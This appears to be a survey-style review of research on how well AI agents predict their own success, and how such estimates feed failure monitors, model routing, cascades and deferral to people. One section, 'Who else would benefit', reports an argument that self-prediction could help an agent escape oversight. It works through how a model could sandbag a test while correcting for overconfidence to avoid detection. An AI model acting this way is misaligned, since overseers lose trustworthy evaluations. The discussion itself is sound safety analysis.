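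The Sonnet models' AUROC improved at first and later fell below its starting value. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve and slowly on those they failed, so the difference in confidence eventually shrank. AUROC recovered for several of these models when they were asked to reflect on the finished work. Models with reasoning switched on did no better than the others.

The agents in the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues instead became less confident as they worked. Between the first and last checkpoints, average confidence fell from 67 to 47 percent for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 87 to 67 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Claude Opus 4.5's average fell the most, ending below the true success rate of 27 percent. Its confidence fell by 46 percentage points on runs that succeeded and 38 on runs that failed, so falling confidence did not indicate that a run would fail.

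Early estimates fail partly because agents change course. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave five open models, including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, questions that require long web searches. Halfway through a run, the models' stated confidence predicted success with an average AUROC of 0.60. This was still below 0.70 at 90 percent of the run, then reached 0.85 at the end. On BrowseComp, the hardest set of searches, runs averaged 8.5 explicit changes of direction, and 87 percent had at least one.

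One task was to identify a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. The agent first searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, then for headmasters who had taught a Nobel laureate. Its confidence fell from 70 to 55 percent before it combined the clues in a search and found the right man. Its lower confidence probably reflected the current line of search, which it could abandon, rather than the whole task. Li and colleagues found that the correlation between confidence and outcome was below 0.15 before the last change of direction and between 0.3 and 0.5 five steps after it. The pattern also held among tasks of similar difficulty.

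### Asking a reviewer to find bugs

Kaddour and colleagues also compared two ways of reviewing finished work. A standard reviewer judged whether a change was correct, and a second reviewer had to look for bugs before giving an estimate. The tasks came from SWE-bench Pro and required changing 107 lines of code on average.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
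| Average estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Standard review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Bug-finding review | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| Brier score, standard review | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.36 |
| Brier score, bug-finding review | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Brier score, constant forecast | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.20 |

In one task, a change added an identifier to the list of fields that a library catalogue fetches. The standard reviewer gave the change an 85 percent chance of being right. The bug-finding reviewer gave it 25 percent after it found that another function would still leave the identifier out of the output, and the change failed.

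When most of the work is wrong, a prompt that simply lowers every estimate will also improve calibration. To separate this effect from better judgement, Kaddour and colleagues compared how much the bug-finding prompt lowered estimates, on average, for correct and incorrect work. For GPT, the reductions were about equal, at 11 points on correct work and 12 on incorrect work. Platt scaling of the standard estimates gave a much lower calibration error and avoided the bug-finding prompt's higher cost of $0.52 per task. For Gemini, the reductions were 5 points on correct work and 18 on incorrect work, and for Claude they were 8 and 16. These differences suggest that bug-finding improved discrimination for Gemini and Claude, but neither difference is statistically significant.

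With 100 tasks, the AUROCs are also very uncertain. Claude's rose from 0.55 (95 percent interval 0.42 to 0.67) under standard review to 0.64 (0.51 to 0.76) under bug-finding. Gemini solved only 22 tasks, so its scores depend on few successes.

A smaller test on 25 tasks checked whether models favour their own work. GPT gave its own changes an average 74 percent chance of success and Gemini's 51 percent, which Kaddour and colleagues interpret as self-preference. But Gemini also rated GPT's changes higher than its own, at 91 percent compared with 72 percent. GPT solved more tasks, so both models may have rated its changes higher because they were better.

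### Easy tasks, good attempts and long runs

An AUROC calculated over many tasks reflects both how well a predictor tells easy tasks from hard ones and how well it tells successful attempts from failed ones at the same task. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues illustrate the difference with two repairs to Django, a web framework. An agent succeeded in nine of ten attempts at the first repair and one of ten at the second. A predictor that gives every attempt its task's success rate has an AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 attempts. Within either task its AUROC is 0.5, because every attempt gets the same number.

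With thousands of tasks, almost every pair of one successful and one failed run involves different tasks or different agents. In their largest collection, 80,036 coding runs by Llama 3 models, a predictor that used only each model's failure rate on each task reached an AUROC of 0.945. Such a predictor is useful for deciding whether to start a task, which depends on p, but not for deciding whether to stop a particular attempt. Barkan and colleagues and Kaddour and colleagues scored one run per task for each model, so their results cannot separate the ability to predict how often a model succeeds at a task from the ability to predict whether a particular attempt will succeed.

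Hathidara identified a further problem in ALFWorld, a text game in which agents do household chores. Failing runs last much longer than successful ones. Suppose one attempt at a task succeeds after 5 steps and another fails after 50. A predictor that gives later steps lower confidence has an AUROC of 0.95 over all the steps, because most of the failing run's steps come after the fifth. But it gives both runs the same confidence at each of the first 5 steps, so it couldn't have been used at step 5 to predict which run would fail.

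The table gives AUROCs for an untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct agent on 128 ALFWorld tasks.

| Steps compared | Agent's confidence | Step count alone |
|---|---|---|
| All steps, all tasks | 0.740 | 0.817 |
| All steps, within a task | 0.651 | 0.750 |
| First three steps, all tasks | 0.689 | 0.499 |
| First three steps, within a task | 0.606 | near 0.5 |
| Same step, within a task | 0.633 | 0.5 |

Over whole runs, step count predicted success better than the agent's confidence did, even among runs of the same task. Over the first three steps, when stopping a run would save the most, step count was useless, but the agent's confidence was still somewhat predictive. The within-task figure of 0.606 comes from only 20 tasks with both successes and failures, and its 95 percent interval runs from 0.515 to 0.696.

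Run length also does not reliably predict success across different agents. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Esfandyaridoulabi et al., 2026) examined 9,374 runs by 19 coding agents on the same tasks. Each agent's failed runs were longer than its successful ones, but when different agents attempted the same task, the successful runs were often longer. A more careful agent may take longer and be more likely to succeed.

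### What training on outcomes changed

Hathidara trained the ALFWorld agent to state its confidence at every step, with a reward based on the Brier score of that confidence against the run's final result. Four versions of the reward cut the expected calibration error from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Much of this improvement came from the agent learning that most steps belong to failing runs. The Brier score over all steps fell from 0.250 to between 0.044 and 0.054, but always forecasting the success rate would score about the same.

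The confidence estimates also got better at separating successful runs from failed ones, mainly when the runs were on different tasks. AUROC across all tasks, measured over the first three steps, rose from 0.689 to between 0.737 and 0.790. A version trained only to write its confidence in the right format reached 0.708. Among the 10 percent of early steps with the highest confidence, the share from successful runs rose from 49 percent to between 56 and 66 percent. The agent solved about as many tasks as before.

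On ALFWorld, the agent learned to recognize earlier which tasks it would fail, but training did not clearly improve its ability to predict which attempts at the same task would fail. On TextWorld, another text game, within-task AUROC over the first three steps rose by 0.070 on tasks that allowed a direct comparison. But the trained agent's overall within-task AUROC was only 0.506, where 0.5 is chance, and a control experiment could not show whether the confidence reward or better formatting caused the gain.

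These results come from small models with one training run per reward. The reward may also need to compare attempts at the same task directly for an agent to learn to tell them apart.

### Monitors that stop a run

An outside monitor can stop an agent's run that seems likely to fail. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) report that probes on an agent's activations can predict failure from the first round of interaction. When set to keep 90 percent of the runs that would succeed, their monitor saved 1.5 to 8.8 times as much computing as the best monitor with a single checkpoint. A signal that appears so early may mostly reflect the difficulty of the task.

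Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found little information early in a run about whether that individual attempt would succeed. On the Llama 3 runs, a predictor that observed the agent's run had a within-task AUROC of 0.52 after two turns, 0.54 after five and 0.65 after twenty. On runs by the larger Qwen3-Coder-480B, the AUROC stayed at about 0.50 throughout the first twenty turns. In their simulations, stopping runs early became worthwhile only when within-task AUROC reached roughly 0.84 to 0.93.

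Tests on newer models give somewhat higher scores, but they again include differences between tasks. In *StopLoss*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) had models judge runs on SWE-bench Verified and compared only moments when the agents had spent similar amounts. Three GPT-5.6 models scored between 0.60 and 0.63 when judging GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.75 when judging Claude Sonnet 4.6, while step count alone stayed near 0.5. Even so, monitoring with Opus 5 raised the cost per solved task by 35 percent, because the checks cost more than they saved.

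Liang and colleagues also trained small models on the outcomes of past runs to serve as a much cheaper monitor. On SWE-bench Verified, this monitor lowered the cost per solved task by 4.5 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna. It kept 99 percent of the successful runs but stopped only 5 percent of the failing ones. On SWE-bench Pro, it saved 24 percent but stopped 28 percent of the runs that would have succeeded.

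### Measures of an agent's reliability

An agent's success rate describes only part of its expected behavior. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve measures in four groups. The consistency measures cover whether repeated runs have similar results, actions and costs. The robustness measures cover how well an agent handles tool failures, changes in data formats and reworded instructions. The predictability measures are calibration error, AUROC and the Brier score. The safety measures cover how often an agent breaks rules and how much harm results.

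Rabanser and colleagues measure how consistent an agent's results are by averaging (2p̂ − 1)² over tasks, where p̂ is the share of successful runs on a task. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. The score equals 1 − 4p̂(1 − p̂), so it falls as the variance of correctness, p̂(1 − p̂), rises. They used five runs per task, so an agent with a true success rate of 0.5 on every task would still score 0.2 on average, because p̂ varies by chance.

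The study covered 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The agents rated their confidence after finishing each task. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench, a simulation of customer service, but not on GAIA, a set of research and file-handling tasks, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors. Calibration looked better on these 26 tasks than on all 50, since a wrong answer key makes a rightly confident agent look overconfident.

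They describe their measures as independent of accuracy. But their overall predictability score is 1 minus the Brier score, and even a constant forecaster scores higher as the success rate rises above one half. Some of the apparent progress in predictability could therefore come from higher accuracy.

### Who else would benefit from better forecasts

Barkan and colleagues point out that better self-prediction could also help an agent do harm. An agent carrying out a cyberattack or trying to escape human oversight risks detection each time an action fails, so it would benefit from knowing which actions to avoid. They argue that poor self-knowledge currently limits some of these risks, but that calibration could improve quickly.

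Barkan and colleagues make a similar argument about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately scores below its ability on a test. Suppose a model aims for 50 correct answers out of 100. It estimates that it can answer 80 of the questions, but it can answer only 60 of those. If it tries 50 of the 80 at random and deliberately gets the other 50 questions on the test wrong, it will get about 38 right. They expect such a shortfall to be large enough to detect.

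That protection is fragile, because a model with an estimate of its average overconfidence could correct for it by trying 67 questions instead of 50, without identifying which answers were wrong. Choosing a safe moment for a risky action is harder, because it requires discrimination between likely successes and likely failures, which recalibration cannot provide. An attacker may also find it harder to learn from experience than the contractors in the second experiment, who could fail several times and continue.

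The experiments do not measure these dangers directly, because they used ordinary programming tasks and because a model's stated confidence may differ from whatever guides its actions. Barkan and colleagues suggest asking for forecasts in tests where models try to get harmful code past a monitor. This would show whether the models can recognize the attempts likely to succeed.

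## Using the estimates to choose a model or the number of attempts

A success estimate can show whether a question is worth sending to a more expensive model. If a correct result is worth V and an attempt costs c, an attempt with success rate p is worth pV − c on average. Let the weaker of two models have success rate p₁ and cost c₁, and the stronger one p₂ and c₂. The stronger model is the better choice when

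(p₂ − p₁) × V > c₂ − c₁

Suppose the weaker model succeeds 80 percent of the time at $0.01 per attempt, and the stronger one 90 percent of the time at $0.05. The stronger model adds an average of 0.1 correct results per attempt for an extra $0.04, so it is the better choice when the value of a correct result, V, is more than $0.40. With more than two models, the best choice has the highest pV − c, where p is the model's success rate and c is its cost per attempt. If a wrong answer does harm worth H, V + H replaces V in both calculations.

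### Why differences matter more than levels

The rule depends on p₂ − p₁, so an error that affects both estimates equally cancels out. Suppose the true success rates are 0.5 and 0.6, the costs are as before and a correct result is worth $1, which makes the stronger model worth its price. A forecaster who estimates 0.7 and 0.8 is 20 percentage points too high on both models but still picks the right one. Estimating 0.55 for both gives a capability loss 16 times lower but leads to the wrong choice. The absolute success rates matter when one option is to make no attempt, because that choice depends on whether pV exceeds c.

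A good AUROC for each model doesn't guarantee that the estimates will help choose between models either. A predictor that estimates only how hard a question is for models in general can separate each model's successes from its failures without showing which model to use. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore measure concordance in *The Routing Plateau*. They take every pair of models in which one got a question right and the other got it wrong, and count how often the router gave the higher estimate to the model that was right. Random guessing scores 0.5. On their own set of questions, with nine models, 12 routers scored between 0.64 and 0.67.

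Another approach is to estimate directly how likely a stronger option is to give a better answer than a weaker one. In *Learning How Hard to Think*, Damani, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) trained a router to do this. It matched the quality of always using the stronger option while calling it for only 50 to 75 percent of queries.

### Routers and cascades

A router chooses a model before any answer is generated. A cascade runs a cheap model first, checks its answer, and calls a stronger model if the answer looks wrong. *RLCascadeRouter* (2026) points out that most routers can't switch models after an answer is generated, and that most cascades can't freely choose the next model.

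FrugalGPT and RouteLLM are well-known early versions of these two ideas. FrugalGPT, a cascade from 2023, used a small trained language model to score each answer and a threshold to decide when to stop, as *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) describes. RouteLLM, a router, learned from human preferences when to use the stronger of two models. People can prefer a wrong answer, so these preferences were only loosely related to success rates.

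A cascade can do better than the stronger model alone, but only with a good checker. In the example above, suppose the checker rejects 20 percent of the cheap model's answers. Leaving out the cost of checking, the cascade costs $0.01 + 0.2 × $0.05 = $0.02 per question, whichever answers the checker rejects. The success rate varies much more:

| Answers rejected | Stronger model's success on them | Cascade's success rate |
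|---|---|---|
| Exactly the wrong ones | 90% | 98% |
| Exactly the wrong ones | 50% | 90% |
| A random fifth | 90% | 82% |

The stronger model has an overall success rate of 90 percent in every row. In the second row, it solves everything the cheap model solves and half of what the cheap model gets wrong. Escalation raises the overall success rate by the share of questions passed on, multiplied by the difference between the two models' success rates on those questions. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (2026) therefore relates the gain to AUROC terms for both the current model and the later ones. A score that is low only when a question is hard for every model will identify many of the cheap model's failures, but the stronger model will also fail on many of those questions.

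The cheap model's cost is already spent when the checker scores its answer. If r is the confidence in that answer, calling the stronger model is worthwhile when (p₂ − r)V exceeds c₂. With V at $1, that means whenever r is below 0.85. Estimating r requires response calibration because r concerns one particular answer, while estimating p₂ requires capability calibration. The absolute accuracy of the estimates matters more here than in routing, since r and p₂ usually come from different methods and their errors may not cancel. The estimate of p₂ should also take into account that the cheap model seems to have failed on the question. In the second row of the table, 0.9 would be far too high for the questions passed on.

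*A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs* (2024) concludes that cascades have an advantage only when the estimate made after the answer is much better than the one made before it. A program with reliable tests meets that condition, but an essay on tenancy law may not. A router is also preferable when the cheap model is slow, costs nearly as much as the strong one, or fails on many of the questions. Some systems combine routing and cascading. According to the survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026), CRE-Router first keeps whole groups of similar questions away from cheap models that are unlikely to answer them, then checks individual answers from the rest.

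### Routing with probes

Lugoloobi and colleagues tested whether their probes were good enough for routing. Their pool had five options: Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and gpt-oss-20b at low, medium and high reasoning effort. A separate probe for each option estimated its chance of success, p̂, and the router chose the option with the highest

p̂ − λ × cost

with costs rescaled to run from 0 to 1. This is the routing rule divided by V, so a small λ means that correct answers are valuable. On the MATH test set, a λ of 0.1 amounts to valuing a correct answer at seven or eight cents. Every option answered by majority vote over five attempts, and the costs come from one provider's prices.

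| Policy on MATH | Accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Always Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 82.7% | $3.28 |
| Always gpt-oss-20b, medium effort | 91.4% | $11.78 |
| Always gpt-oss-20b, high effort | 92.0% | $40.00 |
| Router, λ = 0.2 | 91.7% | $10.35 |
| Router, λ = 0.1 | 92.1% | $12.56 |
| Router, λ = 0 | 93.1% | $26.18 |
| Perfect knowledge of the results | 95.7% | $6.44 |

Lugoloobi and colleagues report that their router matches high effort for $12.56 instead of $40, a saving of about 70 percent. But always using medium effort saves just as much and loses only 0.6 points of accuracy. The router at λ = 0.2 is 12 percent cheaper than that simpler policy and about equally accurate. They also tried a rule that used medium-effort gpt-oss-20b whenever the probe gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B less than a 60 percent chance of success. This rule matched the accuracy of always using medium effort and cost 17 percent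 less. These smaller savings are a fairer measure of what the estimates contribute.

The probes limited how well the router worked. With perfect knowledge of the results, a router would have sent 87 percent of the MATH problems to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the cheapest option, but at λ = 0.1 the real router sent it only 40 percent. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, where the high-effort probe ranked problems worse than chance, the router matched the 93.3 percent accuracy of always using high effort, and cost $1.13 instead of $1.74. At a cheaper setting, it got 83.3 percent for $0.54, no better than always using medium effort for $0.49. On GSM8K, always using Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave 94.5 percent for $0.43, and matching that with the router cost $0.47.

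### Router benchmarks and products

Routing reached ordinary users in 2025 through products such as OpenAI's GPT-5 and Hugging Face's HuggingChat Omni. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten routing methods using 33 models and 21 datasets. Among 13 large models, GPT-5 had the best average accuracy. The best routers beat it by up to 4 percent, or matched it at up to 31.7 percent lower cost. Both figures are somewhat optimistic because they come from each router's best setting, chosen after the results were known. Cutting costs without losing accuracy proved difficult with some methods, including FrugalGPT. OpenRouter's commercial automatic router scored 24.7 percent below GPT-5, but it chose from a different pool of models, so the gap may not be entirely due to its routing.

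A router is more useful when the models it chooses from are specialized. Li and colleagues compared 20 small models and found that different ones did best in mathematics, code and logic. A model's intended specialty does not always predict its strengths, however. Fin-R1, which was built for financial reasoning, was among the best at code. The best routers did almost as well as a policy of using the most accurate model for each dataset, which suggests that they mainly identify the kind of task.

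*Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (Lee, 2026) found the same with newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. Fourteen models answered 294 questions covering seven task types in Korean, English and Hindi. A fixed table that assigned a model to each combination of task type and language got 262 questions right for $3.33, while the best single model got 245 right for $7.69. Lee built and scored the table on the same questions, so part of the gain in accuracy is probably luck. Grades also varied between runs, and 5.37 percent of them changed when Lee reran all the models with identical settings at temperature 0. Luck is less likely to explain why the table cost less than half as much. A company could build such a table from the class success rates it already measures, without estimating success on individual questions.

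More elaborate routers have improved little on simple ones. Lu and colleagues compared 21 methods on five benchmarks, and the top five differed by an average of 0.22 percentage points. A method that looks up how each model did on the most similar past questions was among the top two on every benchmark. Expanding the training set from 23,000 to 302,000 questions and fine-tuning a larger text encoder raised accuracy by an average of 1.24 points. Some leading routers chose different models for up to 70 percent of questions, but when two routers disagreed, each did better than the other about equally often.

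Choosing how much effort a model should put in may be easier than choosing between models. *VidRouteBench* (2026) found almost no predictable specialization among twelve closed models on RewardBench, a test of judging answers. For video generation, where the options included cheaper and more expensive settings, the prompt did help predict which setting would do best.

### Luck and shared failures

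Researchers usually compare routers with an oracle, an imaginary router that knows every result and picks a model that answered correctly whenever there is one. In the tests by Lu and colleagues, the best routers were 10.6 to 29.4 points below the oracle. Part of such a gap can be luck. Suppose two identical models each have p = 0.6 on every question, and their answers are independent. At least one of them is right on 84 percent of questions, so the oracle beats either model by 24 points, even though there is nothing for a router to learn.

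Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026), in *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, found nearly this situation in five versions of one model that differed only in their random starting point for training. Sampling noise could account for 0.096 of the estimated oracle gap of 0.113. Lu and colleagues tested for noise by replacing single grades with majority grades over ten answers, and about 93 percent of their gap remained. They used distinct models rather than versions of one model, so a larger real gap is plausible. But the 93 percent is only a rough figure, because they compared the oracle's score under majority grades with the routers' scores under single grades.

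Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026) show in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* that the largest possible gain from routing is the chance that the best model fails on a question while another succeeds. If all the models fail on the same questions, the gain is zero, however much they differ in other ways. For eight small models on four benchmarks, this chance ranged from 9.7 to 30.7 percent. The best router that saw only the question achieved 7.5 to 14.4 percent of the possible gain.

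Multiple-choice questions exaggerate what a router could achieve. If eight models guess independently among four options, at least one is right 90 percent of the time. Three of the four benchmarks were multiple-choice, including the one with the largest gap. On the fourth, GSM8K, the gap was still 20 points.

Shared failures also affect which models belong in a pool. Suppose the best model solves 80 percent of questions. A second model that solves 78 percent, all of which the best model also solves, adds nothing to accuracy, though it might be cheaper. A model that solves only 60 percent, but solves half of the questions the best model fails, could add ten points. Shihab and colleagues therefore suggest adding whichever model solves the most questions that the current pool gets wrong. They prove that this method gains at least 63 percent as much extra coverage as the best pool of the same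 size. A router is still needed to choose which model to use for each question.

### Dividing attempts among questions

Success rates can also guide how many attempts one model gets at each question. After k attempts, one more attempt adds to the total only if all k failed and the new one succeeds. Its expected gain is therefore p(1 − p)ᵏ, which is also the increase in pass@k. The table gives the gains for three questions.

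| Attempt | p = 0.9 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.500 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 0.090 | 0.250 | 0.048 |
| 3 | 0.009 | 0.125 | 0.045 |
| 4 | 0.001 | 0.063 | 0.043 |
| 5 | 0.000 | 0.031 | 0.041 |

A greedy rule gives each new attempt to the question where it would most increase the expected number of questions solved. This gives the best possible division because each further attempt at a question adds less than the one before. With six attempts, the rule gives two to the easy question, four to the middle one and none to the hard one. The expected number solved is then 1.93, compared with 1.84 if each question gets two attempts.

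Damani and colleagues introduced this method for language models, predicting success rates from the model's activations. On mathematics, it solved as many problems as an even split did while using 25 to 50 percent fewer attempts, when the budget averaged at least eight attempts per problem. On programming, it did better than an even split with small budgets but worse with large ones.

In the programming results, the greedy rule was sensitive to small errors. Half of the problems were impossible for the model, but the predictor gave some of them a 1 percent chance of success. The gain from each further attempt on such a problem appears to fall very slowly, starting at 0.01 and then 0.0099. The rule would therefore make 94 attempts on it before giving an eighth attempt to a problem with p = 0.5, so an error of one percentage point can waste most of the budget. Damani and colleagues avoided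 this by grouping problems with similar predictions and giving each group a single allowance, which averaged impossible problems with very hard ones.

Yang and colleagues applied the greedy rule to MATH-500 and AIME problems with several sources of confidence. Measured success rates gave the best results at every budget. Probes and stated confidence often did better than an even split, and methods with lower capability loss generally divided the attempts better. For gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, stated confidence did about as well as the probe, so customers without access to activations could use the method too. The grade of one sampled answer was a worse guide than the measured success rate. The rule assigns one attempt to a problem with a grade of 1 and none to a problem with a grade of 0, so it has no basis for allocating the rest of the budget. Getting the grade also uses an attempt.

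### What the greedy rule assumes

Both experiments counted a problem as solved if any attempt was correct. In practice, a checker has to identify the correct answer. Suppose the checker accepts every right answer but also one wrong answer in ten, and the model stops at the first accepted answer. For a question with p = 0.9, the accepted answer is right 99 percent of the time. For p = 0.05, it is right only 34 percent of the time (0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1)). Allowing more attempts raises the chance that the checker accepts an answer, but not the chance that an accepted answer is right.

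The greedy rule also divides the attempts before seeing any results, which is unnecessary when a reliable checker reports after each attempt. If the model keeps working on the easiest unsolved question and moves on when it succeeds, six attempts solve 2.10 of the three questions on average. Taking the unsolved questions in turn, which requires no success estimates, solves about 1.96, slightly more than the greedy rule with perfect estimates. Estimates are therefore most useful when attempts have to run at the same time or when checking is slow.

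Like the pass@k formula, the formula for the gain assumes independent attempts and needs p for each question, not a class average. Attempts may not be independent if an agent sees its earlier ones, since it may learn from a mistake or repeat it.

Hard questions may get no attempts, which could be unacceptable if each question comes from a paying customer. In the example, the hard question gets its first attempt only when the budget reaches seven. Guaranteeing every question one attempt would lower the expected total there by only about 0.01. If some questions matter more than others, the rule can multiply each gain by the value of a correct result and divide it by the cost of an attempt.

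The same calculation can compare extra attempts with a stronger model. At the prices in the first example, five attempts by the weaker model cost as much as one by the stronger model. If the weaker model has p = 0.8 on every question and a perfect checker is available, five attempts succeed more than 99.9 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for the stronger model. If the weaker model instead always solves 80 percent of the questions and never solves the rest, five attempts still succeed only 80 percent of the time, so the stronger model is better. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* describes BEST-Route, a system that chooses the model and the number of attempts together for each query.

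## Using the estimates to hand work to people

Deferral means handing a task to a person instead of accepting the model's answer. Deciding when to defer is like choosing between a cheap model and a strong one, except that people cost far more and can handle only a limited number of tasks each day.

### The deferral threshold

Suppose an error costs $50, a person's work on a task costs $5, and the person is right 95 percent of the time. If the model keeps a task with success rate p, its errors cost an average of 50(1 − p) dollars. Handing the task to a person costs $5 for the work plus an average of $2.50 for errors (50 × 0.05), or $7.50 in total. The company should therefore hand over the task when 50(1 − p) is more than 7.50, or equivalently when p is below 0.85.

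With an error cost H, a labour cost c and a person whose success rate is q, the rule is to defer when

p < q − c / H

The formula leaves out the cost of running the model, which is usually small by comparison. If an error costs $5, the threshold is below zero and the model should keep all the work; at $5,000, the threshold is 0.949. As errors get more expensive, the threshold approaches the person's success rate but never exceeds it, because there is no gain in handing work to someone less reliable than the model.

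Near the threshold, overconfidence makes a model keep tasks it should hand to a person. If it estimates a 0.9 chance of success on a task where its true rate is 0.7, it keeps the task at an expected loss of $15 instead of deferring at a cost of $7.50. The person's success rate usually comes from separate records, so errors in the two estimates don't cancel as they can when comparing two models. Coding agents often overestimate their chances by 20 percentage points or more, so they would keep a lot of work that people should do.

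Once the model has answered, the confidence in that answer replaces p, as in a cascade. The person may then only need to check the answer, which can lower c.

### Learning to defer

The person's success rate also varies from task to task. Learning to defer means estimating both rates and comparing them. With the same costs as before, consider two tasks:

| Task | Model's success rate | Person's success rate | Cost if kept | Cost if deferred |
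|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.55 | $20.00 | $27.50 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.99 | $7.50 | $5.50 |

Task A is harder for the model, but the person is even worse at it. Giving A to the person and B to the model costs $35 in total, while the reverse costs $25.50. Giving people the tasks that are harder for the model would therefore assign both tasks wrongly.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard et al., 2026) traces the method to papers from 2018 and 2020 that trained a predictor and its deferral rule together. Later methods add a deferral rule to a finished model, which is the only option for customers of a closed model. Either way, the developer needs records of how people did on the same tasks. These records are costly, and *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) proposes training deferral rules while asking experts far fewer questions.

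The best-known medical test involved image-reading AI rather than language models. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022; published in a medical journal in 2023) introduced a system called CoDoC. It uses the AI's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis from past cases to estimate how often the AI and the clinician are right at each score. CoDoC then defers to the clinician at the scores where the clinician is right more often.

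Researchers tested CoDoC on mammograms from 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had a confirmed cancer within 39 months. In Britain two readers normally examine each mammogram, and a third may settle disagreements.

| | Cancers detected | Women without cancer cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Two readers, with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC, set to find more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC, set to reduce false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |

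The first CoDoC setting would find about 14 more cancers than the readers and raise about 250 more false alarms. For the second setting, Dvijotham and colleagues report 25 percent fewer false alarms and 66 percent less work for clinicians, although the table's percentages imply only about 20 percent fewer false alarms.

CoDoC also reduced false alarms in tuberculosis screening with three of five commercial AI systems. For the other two, no deferral rule based on the AI's score could have significantly improved the results. All these tests used historical records, and Google DeepMind (2023) described the settings as "hypothetical".

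### When staff time runs out

Suppose 300 of a company's 1,000 daily queries fall below the 0.85 threshold, but its staff can handle only 100. They should take the 100 with the largest q − p, the gap between the staff's success rate and the model's estimated one. If the staff are equally good at all the queries, those are the 100 with the lowest p, and the threshold falls to whatever value sends 100 queries to staff. In that case, only the ranking by p matters while the quota is fixed, so an overconfident forecaster with a good AUROC works as well as a calibrated one. The actual values of p matter again when the company decides whether to hire more staff.

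A queue changes the threshold more gradually. Saketos and colleagues add the cost of waiting to the cost of deferral. Suppose each unfinished query costs $0.50 an hour and one person finishes one query an hour. If nine queries are waiting, the next will take ten hours to finish. That adds $5 to the cost of deferring it, and the threshold drops from 0.85 to 0.75. Deferring a query also delays those that arrive later, so the best policy may defer even less.

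The algorithm must learn the model's accuracy at each level of confidence while it runs, and it gets the correct answer to a query only after a person has handled it. It starts with low estimates of that accuracy, because if it relied on the model too early, it would stop collecting the evidence that could correct its estimates. In simulations with Qwen models on mathematics and medical questions, accounting for the queue was essential when experts were slow but made no difference when they answered every query immediately. Unlike real experts, the simulated ones never made mistakes.

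### Gating a language model's answers

Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, tested a simpler setup where the software accepts answers that score above a threshold and sends the rest to a reviewer. They trained a linear probe to judge finished answers from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. The model got 81 percent of the 10,705 test questions right, and almost all of them came from SQuAD, where the answer appears in a given passage.

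At a threshold of 0.5, the accepted answers were 95 percent right and included 76 percent of all the right answers. The gate automated about 65 percent of the work. The model's stated confidence was useless for this purpose because it took only eight different values, and a threshold of 0.5 accepted nearly every answer.

Stated confidence nonetheless had the better expected calibration error, 0.07 compared with 0.22 for the probe. A company using the probe could not directly apply the 0.85 threshold from the deferral formula. It would have to recalibrate the scores first, or choose a threshold using a graded sample of answers. The result may also not extend far beyond SQuAD. On 164 questions about common misconceptions, the probe's AUROC was only 0.62.

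### Deployments in Portugal and Utah

*Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (Marques, Duarte and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that helps Portuguese officials check about 80,000 claims for home energy improvements. GPT-4o reads the invoices and other documents, and the software compares them with the applicant's form. It labels matching items "No Verification Needed" and sends mismatches to a reviewer. The system therefore routes work by whether two records agree, which is easier to verify than a model's confidence.

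Reviewers processed 20.1 percent more claims after they started using the system. In a test on 200 samples, they could skip about 76 percent of the individual checks. The smaller gain in overall productivity suggests these checks were only part of the job. The share of applicants who appealed fell from 25.8 to 20.4 percent. But this was a before-and-after comparison, so the reviewers' growing experience could explain some of the improvement.

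Utah's prescription pilot gives the AI more independence. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), patients can pay $4 to renew any of about 190 medicines through a service called Doctronic. Doctronic's doctors review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before any renewals go out, and the next 1,000 afterwards. In effect, they measure a class success rate for each group. The system then works alone and calls a clinician only when its own rules require it.

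In Utah's AI prescription pilot, the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests between January and September 2026. The company reports 97 percent agreement with doctors and no adverse events. Agreement measured on 250 requests has a standard error of about one percentage point, which is precise enough to judge routine renewals. But even 600 renewals without harm cannot rule out a harm rate of 1 in 200. *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the board wants the pilot halted.

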